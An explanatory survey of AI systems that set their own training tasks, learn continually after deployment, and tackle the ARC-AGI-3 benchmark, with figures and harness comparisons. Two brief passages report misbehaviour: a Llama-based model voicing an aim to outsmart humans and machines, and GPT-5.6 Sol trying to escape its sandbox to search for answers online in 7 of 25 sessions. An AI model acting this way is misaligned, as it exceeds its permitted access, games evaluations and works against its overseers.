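With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is 0.47 when the solver's true success rate is 0.1, and 0.50 when it is 0.5. It peaks at about 0.65 when the solver succeeds roughly a quarter of the time. A proposer that sets extremely hard tasks therefore risks earning nothing, which pushes it back towards moderate difficulty.

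A coding model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. A version based on Meta's Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning, such as a stated aim to outsmart humans and machines.

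The proposer's reward accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that a general-purpose model improved by 7.0 points with the full method and by 5.6 when they trained only the solver. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the final score by 3 points. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with a coding model. Rewarding the proposer raised the coding average from 55.0% to 56.9% but left mathematics about the same, at 47.7% compared with 48.0% without the reward, though the solver-only figures come from a single run. Much of the benefit seems to come from using a model that could already write varied problems and an interpreter that could check the answers.

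### SEAgent: learning unfamiliar software

Most computer tasks don't come with a correct answer to check against. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built SEAgent, a system that learns to use unfamiliar applications by looking at screenshots and operating the mouse and keyboard. One model performs the tasks, a second judges each step, and a third writes the curriculum.

The judge first describes the application's buttons and menus. The curriculum model uses this description to write a software guidebook and a first set of about 150 basic tasks. The agent attempts them, and the judge describes how the screen changed and which actions helped or caused a failure. Training then makes the helpful actions more likely and the ones that caused failures less likely. Meanwhile, the curriculum model adds what it has learned to the guidebook and writes harder tasks for the next phase.

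Sun and colleagues tested SEAgent on five applications, including the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code. The agent started with an average success rate of 11.3%. Separate specialists for each application reached 32.2%, while one agent trained on all five at once reached 30.6%. The best result, 34.5%, came from training one model on the specialists' successful attempts and then training it further. Human users scored 74.5%. The gains levelled off after three phases, and the tasks were short enough for an expert to finish in fewer than 20 steps.

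The choice of judge made a large difference. The agent's success rate on VS Code was 13.0% before training. Training with a general-purpose judge of 72 billion weights lowered it to 11.6%. The same training method raised it to 34.8% when it used a judge one-tenth the size that Sun and colleagues had trained for the purpose. About three in ten of the attempts this smaller judge accepted on professional and office software had failed. A self-made curriculum can evidently work despite a fair number of wrong verdicts, but not if the judge is too unreliable.

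### SIMA 2: practising in unfamiliar games

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) uses a similar arrangement in three-dimensional games. The agent sees the screen and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse. A version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, proposes tasks that seem achievable from the current situation. Another version scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent trains on its scored attempts. The scores also go back to the version that proposes tasks, which can assign more practice on weak skills.

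DeepMind tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had excluded from the agent's training. The first experiment used a fixed list of tasks, so the agent was not setting its own curriculum. The agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks, but eventually passed all of them and had a higher average score than experienced human players. But the same Gemini-based scorer both trained and assessed the agent, so some of the improvement may reflect the scorer's biases.

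The second experiment, which used the task setter, provides better evidence. The agent had struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which differs from those in its training games. The task setter focused on this weakness until the agent learned to use the menu. People then gave the agent instructions for advancing through the game, and it got much further than it had before practising, building a shelter within an hour.

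DeepMind also had the agent practise in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds. The agent's scores improved on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

### SPADE: writing whole environments

Voyager, SEAgent and SIMA 2 invent tasks within worlds that someone else built. Such worlds are expensive to build. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that major AI companies have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. The paper extends self-play, in which a system generates its own training challenges, so that the system generates the environments too.

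In SPADE, one language model writes a complete environment as a Python program and then learns to act in it. The program contains the rules, the reward and the check for success. In a simple word game, for example, the program picks a secret word, reports which letters of each guess are right, and gives a reward of 1 if the model finds the word within six guesses.

The model also writes a hint for each environment. Its reward for designing environment e is the difference the hint makes:

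$$r_D(e) = R_{\text{with hint}}(e) - R_{\text{without hint}}(e)$$

Suppose the agent earns 0.9 on average with the hint and 0.3 without it. The designer gets the difference, 0.6. The designer earns nothing for an environment that the agent always solves, or for one that it cannot solve even with the hint. This difference estimates regret without requiring a perfect player. On its own, however, it could also reward a game of guessing a random password, where a hint containing the password would help enormously but the agent would have nothing to learn.

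To help the designer keep producing new environments, SPADE gives it documents from a large text collection and a memory of earlier environments. Liu, Yu and colleagues found both critical. With a model of 30 billion weights, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best method with fixed environments across eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. In separate training on using software tools, SPADE raised scores on two tests by 5.7 and 13.9 points. These tests were not part of training, so what the model learned carried over to tasks it had not designed.

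### What people fixed in advance

| System | Type of task | Verifier or judge | Environment | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Discovering varied things in Minecraft | A second copy of GPT-4 | Minecraft, controlled through code | GPT-4 |
| Absolute Zero | Three types of question about short programs | Python | Python | Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion weights |
| SEAgent | Operating office and professional software | A model trained on 860 evaluations by GPT-4o | Five applications | UI-TARS, a computer-use model with 7 billion weights |
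| SIMA 2 | Skills for advancing in ASKA; mostly navigation in Genie 3 | Gemini, with scoring rules that people had adjusted to match human judgements | ASKA and Genie 3 | Gemini Flash-Lite, trained further on human gameplay |
| SPADE | Reasoning games and tool use | Checks that the model writes itself, run by Python | Python programs in a standard format | Language models with up to 30 billion weights |

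The "zero data" in Absolute Zero's title refers only to the self-play stage. The Qwen models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that recent methods tend to remove one source of human design at a time, and the methods in the table fit this description. SPADE takes over the design of the environment and much of the definition of success, but it still starts from a pretrained model and uses human documents.

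*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes training that starts without human text. A generator searches through possible computer programs for ones whose output is just difficult enough to teach a second model something. As the two models trained for longer, the second became predictably better at modelling natural data, even though neither had trained on any. This is an early demonstration, but it shows that a self-made curriculum can teach some general structure from scratch.

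### Narrowing variety

A proposer has a strong incentive to keep writing any type of task that earns a high reward. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that proposers drift towards tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare, demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors.

Penalties for repetition help less than they appear to. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that some systems compare a new task only with others in the same batch, so the proposer can return to old ideas in later rounds. Comparing the wording of tasks also misses problems that require the same calculation but share few words, such as one about two trains and one about two boats.

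CompassPlay is an extreme example. Its proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and received a higher reward for new theorems whose proofs would train the solver in a similar way. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies of the original, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) instead stops the proposer from using a random selection of words in each batch, so that it can't settle on one template. This kept the tasks varied throughout training.

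Filtering the tasks also matters. In experiments on predicting a program's output, *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that removing the filter made training collapse irreversibly, regardless of which rewards the proposer and solver received.

### Tasks that are hard but pointless

A success rate shows how difficult a task is, but not whether practising it would teach anything useful. For example, a program might put a number through a thousand steps of scrambled arithmetic and report whether the result is odd. A solver that cannot follow the steps will guess and be right half the time. Learnability gives this task the highest possible score and Absolute Zero gives it 0.5, yet the solver learns nothing from a lucky guess. This is another form of the noisy-television problem, and Python's checks don't catch it because the program always gives the same output.

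CompassPlay tries to measure a task's usefulness directly. For each task x, it computes the gradient g(x), which represents how training on a correct solution would change the solver's weights. It then compares this with $g_{\text{ref}}$, the gradient for a set of problems that represent what the solver should become good at:

$$r(x) = \cos\big(g(x),\, g_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reward is close to 1 if both would push the weights in the same direction, and negative if in opposing directions. This approximates learning progress without training a copy of the solver on every batch of tasks, which an earlier method called SOAR requires. In a direct comparison, CompassPlay scored 1.5 points higher than Absolute Zero's reward on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics.

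However, the target for the coding experiments was a set of 32 mathematics problems with human-approved solutions, which may explain some of the improvement in mathematics. People had again specified what was worth learning, though they needed only 32 examples to do it.

### Tasks that nobody can check

All of these rewards depend on knowing whether an attempt succeeded. In software, researchers can create many checkable tasks. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), for example, has one model insert bugs into real code and learn to fix them. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to longer tasks by having the proposer explore an environment and combine several subtasks that a program can check. As the solver improves, the proposer has to explore further and build longer sequences of subtasks to keep earning rewards.

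Without such a check, the system lacks both correct answers and a measure of how hard each task is. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* predicts that tasks may then alternate between trivial and far too hard. One substitute is a judge like those in SEAgent and SIMA 2, and another is agreement among the solver's own answers. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a system called Agent0 treats the majority answer as correct, which risks teaching the model its own mistakes.

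A hotel robot could easily invent a thousand practice conversations with imaginary guests and make each conversation a little harder than the last. It could check whether it had given the right room number, but it would need a person, or a model of a person, to judge whether the guest would feel welcome.

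## How does a system retain what it learns after deployment?

A system can keep what it learns in its context, written notes, a library of code or its weights. Suppose a guest tells a hotel robot that she is allergic to feathers. The robot can use this fact until the conversation ends, because the sentence is in its context. To bring her a foam pillow next year, it could save a note under her name, write a small program that checks every booking for allergies, or train its weights on the fact.

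### Four places to keep knowledge

| | Context | Notes and memory files | Code and skills | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Users, tools and the model add text | The model or the software around it saves text | The model writes a program and tests it | A training run adjusts the numbers |
| Reading | The model processes the text as it works | Software finds relevant notes and copies them into the context | The model finds a program and runs it | The weights affect every answer |
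| Duration | Until the conversation ends or the text no longer fits | Until someone deletes or rewrites the note | Until someone deletes it or the software it relies on changes | Until later training overwrites it |
| Main cost | Computation for every conversation that needs the text | Search, and space in the context | Testing and maintenance | Training, and testing the whole model again |
| Users affected | Those in one conversation | Anyone whose system shares the file | Anyone whose system shares the library | Everyone who uses that version |
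| Inspection and deletion | Easy | Easy, if someone can find every copy | Possible for a programmer | Very difficult |

The command list in CML is a simple memory file, and Voyager's skill library is a store of code. Both depend on search to retrieve what was learned. Knowledge in the weights doesn't need to be searched for, but a mistake there affects every user of that version of the model.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing certification is a bigger drawback of changing a model's weights than the computation required. After release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests that apply to one exact set of weights, so any update puts them in doubt. A new note can also change how a system behaves, but it leaves the model's certification formally intact.

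*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested how much an agent can improve using only written notes. After each task, the agent turned the feedback into short insights that it could retrieve in later tasks. When the feedback was only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent with a fixed set of documents. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of the fixed-document agent, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the other agent never solved.

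The notes also worked with other models, so they need not be lost when the developer replaces the model.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes, and ordinary training on new data does nothing to keep the old answers in place. If a system learns K tasks in turn, and $R_{i,j}$ is its accuracy on task j just after learning task i, researchers measure the effect as backward transfer:

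$$BWT = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(R_{K,k} - R_{k,k}\big)$$

Suppose a system scores 80% on its first task and 70% on its second just after learning each, but 50% and 60% after learning a third. Its backward transfer is (−30 − 10)/2, or −20 percentage points.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. By the end of training, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts if the training data only repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% if the data presented each fact in 24 varied examples.

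The variety helped because it made later training less likely to cause forgetting of earlier facts. In a second experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others. It still answered 44–48% of questions about the first fact if the ten later facts came with varied examples, but only 8–9% if they came as repeated statements. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Perhaps training on a single repeated sentence teaches a model to give that sentence in answer to any question.

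A model can also retain traces of a fact it seems to have forgotten. O'Neill and colleagues examined facts that the model could no longer answer any questions about. Training had raised the probability the model assigned to the sentence stating each fact, and typically 69% of that increase remained. If a hotel had trained a guest's allergy into its robot's weights, it could not assume the information was gone because the robot had stopped mentioning it.

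### Protecting old weights

One well-known remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It makes weights harder to change the more the old task depends on them. The network minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight i after the old task, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old predictions depend on that weight. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts. If λ is 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss when $F_i$ is 10, but only 0.0125 when $F_i$ is 0.1. Training therefore mostly changes weights that have little effect on the old predictions.

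The method doesn't need the old data, but each new task increases the number of weights to protect and leaves fewer that can change freely for the next task. A simpler remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training. This requires keeping or regenerating those examples, which may contain private information.

Self-distillation uses the model as its own teacher. One copy has the new information in its context, and a second copy without that information learns to give similar answers, which moves the knowledge from the context into the weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) proposed a version called SDFT. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applied a related method to programming problems and found that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO.

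Larger models may not solve the problem of forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a way to update weights from feedback after deployment, cites research in which larger language models forgot more than smaller ones.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) demonstrated this with pairs of classes from ImageNet. A network learned to tell one pair apart, such as cats and houses, then another, for thousands of tasks. Each test covered the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not explain a decline, and the tasks did not get harder on average. Networks got up to 88% of test pictures right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

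A simulated four-legged robot had the same problem. It learned to walk with a standard reinforcement learning method while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. It performed well until the first change, then worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Most of the units (simple computing elements) in its network had become inactive.

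The remedy of Dohare and colleagues, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. The algorithm keeps a running score for each unit i:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{i,k}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and the $w_{i,k}$ are the weights of its connections to the next layer. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or if later units barely use it. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not disturb what the network has already learned. The unit is then exempt from replacement for a while, because it would otherwise have the lowest score again. Replacements are rare. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates.

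Dohare and colleagues also trained a network on 100 classes of pictures, adding five at a time. With standard methods, its final accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all the classes. Continual backpropagation removed the gap. It also kept the walking robot learning when combined with a small penalty on large weights. That penalty alone preserved plasticity in several experiments.

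Sutton, one of the study's co-authors, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with him. The study's experiments don't establish that. In the 100-class experiment, the network kept training on all the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the result. The networks were also small, because a comparable study of large language models would have cost too much. Dohare and colleagues add that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks, so a model that receives only a few updates before it is replaced may never encounter it.

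### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

In the experiments described so far, people or fixed programs prepared the training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which the model prepares its own. Given a new passage, the model writes a "self-edit", which contains text to train on and, in some versions, instructions such as how many times to go through it. Ordinary training on the self-edit then changes the weights.

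SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits. SEAL trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, then asks that copy questions about the passage without giving it the text. It then trains the model to write more self-edits like the best of the five.

The main test used encyclopedia passages and a model with 7 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its context.

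| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own text, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone produced almost no gain, which fits the finding of O'Neill and colleagues that varied examples matter. Training on SEAL's text worked slightly better than training on text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But part of the gain did not require reinforcement learning. Asking the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, rather than list its implications, gave 49.4% before reinforcement learning and 55.6% after it.

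In a second test, SEAL chose how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and which training settings to use. The resulting updates led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. The test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues selected because a small model could solve them with the right settings.

When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for a series of passages, SEAL gradually forgot the earlier ones, though its accuracy on them did not collapse. They had not trained SEAL to preserve old knowledge, and they suggest penalising self-edits that damage it. Self-edits are also slow to test, taking 30 to 45 seconds each, because each test involves training and questioning a whole model. One round for 50 passages took about six hours on two high-end processors.

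In terms of the six decisions, SEAL produces its training data and sometimes chooses the update settings. People chose the passages and wrote the questions that defined success. SEAL allows only a narrow kind of self-edit. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that a system uses to modify itself, including one that collects new data or rewrites the software around the model.

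### Nested Learning: memories that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning*, a 2025 paper by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, compares today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. It traces the problem to the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer's attention mechanism takes in every new word, while the blocks that store long-term knowledge never change after training, and no part of the network operates at a speed in between.

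The design adds intermediate speeds by replacing each long-term block with several blocks that update their weights at different intervals as the model reads. Faster blocks adapt more quickly but overwrite what they have learned sooner. If a fast block loses something useful, a slower block may still hold it and can pass it back.

A model built this way, called Hope, learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that learned both from its context did far worse than when it learned each language separately. Hope, with three added levels of memory, nearly matched the results the ordinary model got when it learned the languages separately. Hope also beat elastic weight consolidation at learning new categories of text, such as types of question that bank customers ask.

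Hope has two versions, and the one without standard attention is much worse at finding exact details. When it had to pick out one of many similar items in a text of about 16,000 tokens, it succeeded 14.8% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the version with standard attention and 61.4% for a transformer. In some variants, the faster blocks return to their starting values when the text ends, so what they learned is lost, much as it is when an ordinary context ends.

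### Comparing notes and weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same series of tests, mostly using a model with 8 billion weights. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions and others changed its weights, but no method was best on every test.

GEPA is a method that rewrites a model's instructions and leaves its weights alone. When the model had to learn tool use, finance and biology in turn, GEPA learned finance fastest but lost almost all of that gain while learning biology. A system can therefore forget even when its weights don't change, because it can overwrite its own instructions. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

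SDFT did badly when the model was trained on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. On facts that had stayed the same, its score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO gained less than GEPA on the changed facts, but without a similar loss on the unchanged ones.

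The ranking of the methods changed again when the model had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise. Each report contains only a faint signal, so the model had to combine evidence from many of them. GRPO and GEPA got worse at predicting future years, while SDFT improved from around 50% to about 62%. The later figures are based on few remaining years of data, so they are weak evidence that SDFT had found a lasting pattern.

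### What products do

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn about individual users mainly through memory. They save details from conversations and add relevant details to the context of later conversations. Users can delete saved details. According to *Learning on the Job*, the weights of deployed agents in 2026 change infrequently, if at all.

Cursor, Javed's example of continual learning, is the clearest case of a product that updates a model's weights based on use. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains Tab on which suggestions people accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. It says most other providers release a new model every few months. For Composer, its coding agent, Cursor reports a new version about every five hours.

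The company still decides what counts as good feedback and when to train. Everyone gets the same update, so one programmer's habits have almost no effect on the model.

Factories are another natural market because their products and conditions keep changing. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec has added a continual-learning feature to its image-recognition software. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with other methods, including using a separate model for each configuration. The study used past data, but it shows a case where updating weights is useful because the machines produce too much data to store.

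### Whether notes count as learning

Sutton considers the term "continual learning" redundant because, as he told Sequoia Capital, "all learning is continual." He said people treat learning as a separate phase only because of the current AI boom. Dupoux and colleagues take a similar position. On this view, a model with a notebook is like a patient with amnesia, who can look up what happened yesterday but is no more skilled than before.

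*Learning on the Job* takes the opposite view and describes its agent as learning continually without changing its weights. If experience lets the agent solve tasks today that it failed last week, it has learned by any practical measure. This definition applies to the whole system, not just the model. Like the agent, people rely on notes and manuals, but they also change in other ways.

Part of the dispute is about words, but the two sides also disagree about what notes can do. For isolated facts, notes seem to work better than weight updates. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, the model answered 91% of questions correctly when the relevant fact was in its prompt, and 46% when it relied on its weights after twenty updates. The comparison is biased towards notes, because the answers behind the 91% were graded more leniently and the researchers had already selected the right fact. Even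 so, a hotel robot would do better to look up a guest's allergy than to rely on its weights.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that rewriting a model's prompt is not enough for most kinds of change, but it mainly tested one fairly small model, and stronger models may write and use notes better. It also found that notes can improve skills. A written playbook raised an agent's completion rate on three-step Gmail tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. The case for changing a model's weights is strongest when the lesson is hard to put into words, such as a faint pattern across thousands of reports.

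## How well do current systems learn unfamiliar environments unaided?

SIMA 2 learned an unfamiliar game by practising it many times. People usually need much less practice, and a few minutes of trying things out can be enough to see what a new puzzle game is about. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether AI agents can do the same.

### Games without instructions

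Each game in ARC-AGI-3 is a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The agent receives the grid and a list of available actions, but it isn't told which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win. For example, one action might move a small blue shape to the right. After a few moves, the shape touches a white cross and a pattern in the corner rotates. The agent might have to guess that the pattern is a key, that it must match a symbol on a door, and that reaching the door ends the level.

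ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games require. An agent has to explore, because it gets most of its information by acting. It also has to build a model that predicts what its actions will do, work out which situation to aim for, and plan how to reach it.

In terms of the six decisions, the agent notices gaps in its understanding and obtains its own data. By choosing the game, people chose what the agent should learn. They also defined success, although the agent has to discover that definition. Its weights stay the same, so it stores what it learns in its context, its notes or the programs it writes.

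People took the test with the same information as the AI systems. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers revised or dropped environments that were too difficult, and that at least two people independently beat each remaining game. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game is solvable, though many players fail at some of them.

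Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a separate, semi-private set that it does not publish. Developers can tune a system to the public games, even without meaning to, so semi-private scores are better evidence of how a system handles unfamiliar environments.

### Counting actions

An agent could finish many games by trying everything. StochasticGoose, an early entry, won a preview competition by brute force, searching only among actions that changed the picture. Its developer discusses in an interview with Scarfe why its performance fell sharply once the organisers began to score efficiency.

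The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, it compares the number of actions a that the agent needed with a baseline h, which comes from people playing the game for the first time:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and the credit for beating the baseline is capped. The final score combines all levels and games, so an agent reaches 100% only if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for a long time or test a plan in its own program without lowering its score.

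The baseline is demanding for people too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### Scores in 2026

The table shows official scores during the year. ARC Prize obtained them with its own harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

| Month | Model | Official score |
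|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The March figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A Chinese report, 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), gives 0.37%. By either figure, the best models could barely play in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays along with the models' reasoning. In some of them, a model correctly identified what one action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

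By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down a game's rules as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves.

ARC Prize measured a second official score for Astra on the semi-private games, 99.9%, using a different harness. EconoTimes (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score.

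*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises ARC Prize's results of 4 December, which show the same gap. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, but scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%, but 49.8% with the standard harness.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI examined the effect of the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The model writes private reasoning before each action, and the official harness deleted this reasoning as soon as the action was complete. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game again at every turn.

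The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 40 grids. After a few dozen moves, the model began to lose the observations it had used to work out the rules.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains information about the games.

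ARC Prize's two current harnesses differ in a similar way. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that a model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards, so extra reasoning effort made almost no difference once its earlier reasoning was preserved.

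OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which score is fair. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize chose a generic harness to expose models' weaknesses and make comparisons between companies fair. OpenAI counters that its models are trained to rely on their earlier reasoning and always have it in ordinary use. The higher score is more informative about how well a system learns by itself, because deleting an agent's reasoning after each move mostly tests how well it can write notes to itself, which is a useful skill but only part of learning.

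### Schema: writing the rules as a program

Some developers built harnesses that do much more. For example, the company Impossible Research built Schema with researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University. Schema makes a model work like a physicist, proposing laws and checking them against observations.

The first task is to decide what the law is about. The model turns the coloured cells into objects, properties and relations that it can track, such as a blue block at a certain position. It then writes a program f that predicts how an action changes the situation. If $s_t$ is the situation at step t and $a_t$ the action taken, a correct program gives

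$$f(s_t, a_t) = s_{t+1}$$

for every step on record. Suppose the program moves the block one cell to the right at each press, but the record contains a press after which the block stayed where it was. The prediction is wrong for that step, so the model has to revise the program. If there was a grey cell to the right of the block, the model might add a rule that grey cells are walls, and then check whether the new version fits all the earlier steps as well.

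Once the program fits, the model uses it to plan. It can try many sequences of moves inside the program and play only the best one in the real game, which saves actions. If the game does something unexpected, the model revises both the program and the plan.

This procedure addresses the mistake in the spring replays, because a model that captures what one action does but not how the game works will soon make a wrong prediction. But a program can fit every recorded step and still be wrong about a part of the game the agent hasn't reached, so the agent must keep testing the program.

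On the public games, Schema scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% with a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. This raises the average somewhat, because it replaces some scores that were low by chance.

### AVO and a plain coding environment

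NVIDIA (2026) completed all 183 levels of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a score of 100%, using Claude Opus 5 and a system called AVO. NVIDIA had developed AVO to speed up the low-level programs that run on its chips. The main agent inspects its situation, makes a plan, tries it, evaluates the result, and stores what it learns in a lasting memory. A supervisor monitors the overall search and can step in when progress stalls. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the agent and replaced only the task-specific tools and evaluation.

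An elaborate harness may not be necessary. The developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 an ordinary coding environment, a command for taking actions and a file recording what had happened so far. He wrote no code for ARC-AGI-3 and did not ask the model to build a simulator. According to 新智元, Opus 5 finished 24 of the 25 public games in a single run and scored 96.2%. It wrote 269 programs, including code for reading the grid in every game, search functions in 23 games and working simulators in nine. The run cost $540.

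GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same environment and used about three times as many actions. In 7 of its 25 sessions, it also tried to escape its sandbox, the closed-off space where it ran, to look for answers online. The attempts failed because the sandbox had no internet connection. Opus 5 made no such attempt. A benchmark of this kind measures learning only if the agent cannot look up the solution.

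### What the harness contributed

| Harness | Designer | Model | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official harness, July | ARC Prize | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| Official harness, July | ARC Prize | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 38.3% |
| Plain coding environment | Jeremy Berman | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 73.7% |
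| Schema | Impossible Research and two universities | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 95.4% |
| Plain coding environment | Jeremy Berman | Claude Opus 5 | Public | 96.2% |
| AVO | NVIDIA | Claude Opus 5 | Public | 100% |
| Standard | ARC Prize | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | ARC Prize, using the provider's memory features | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 99.9% |

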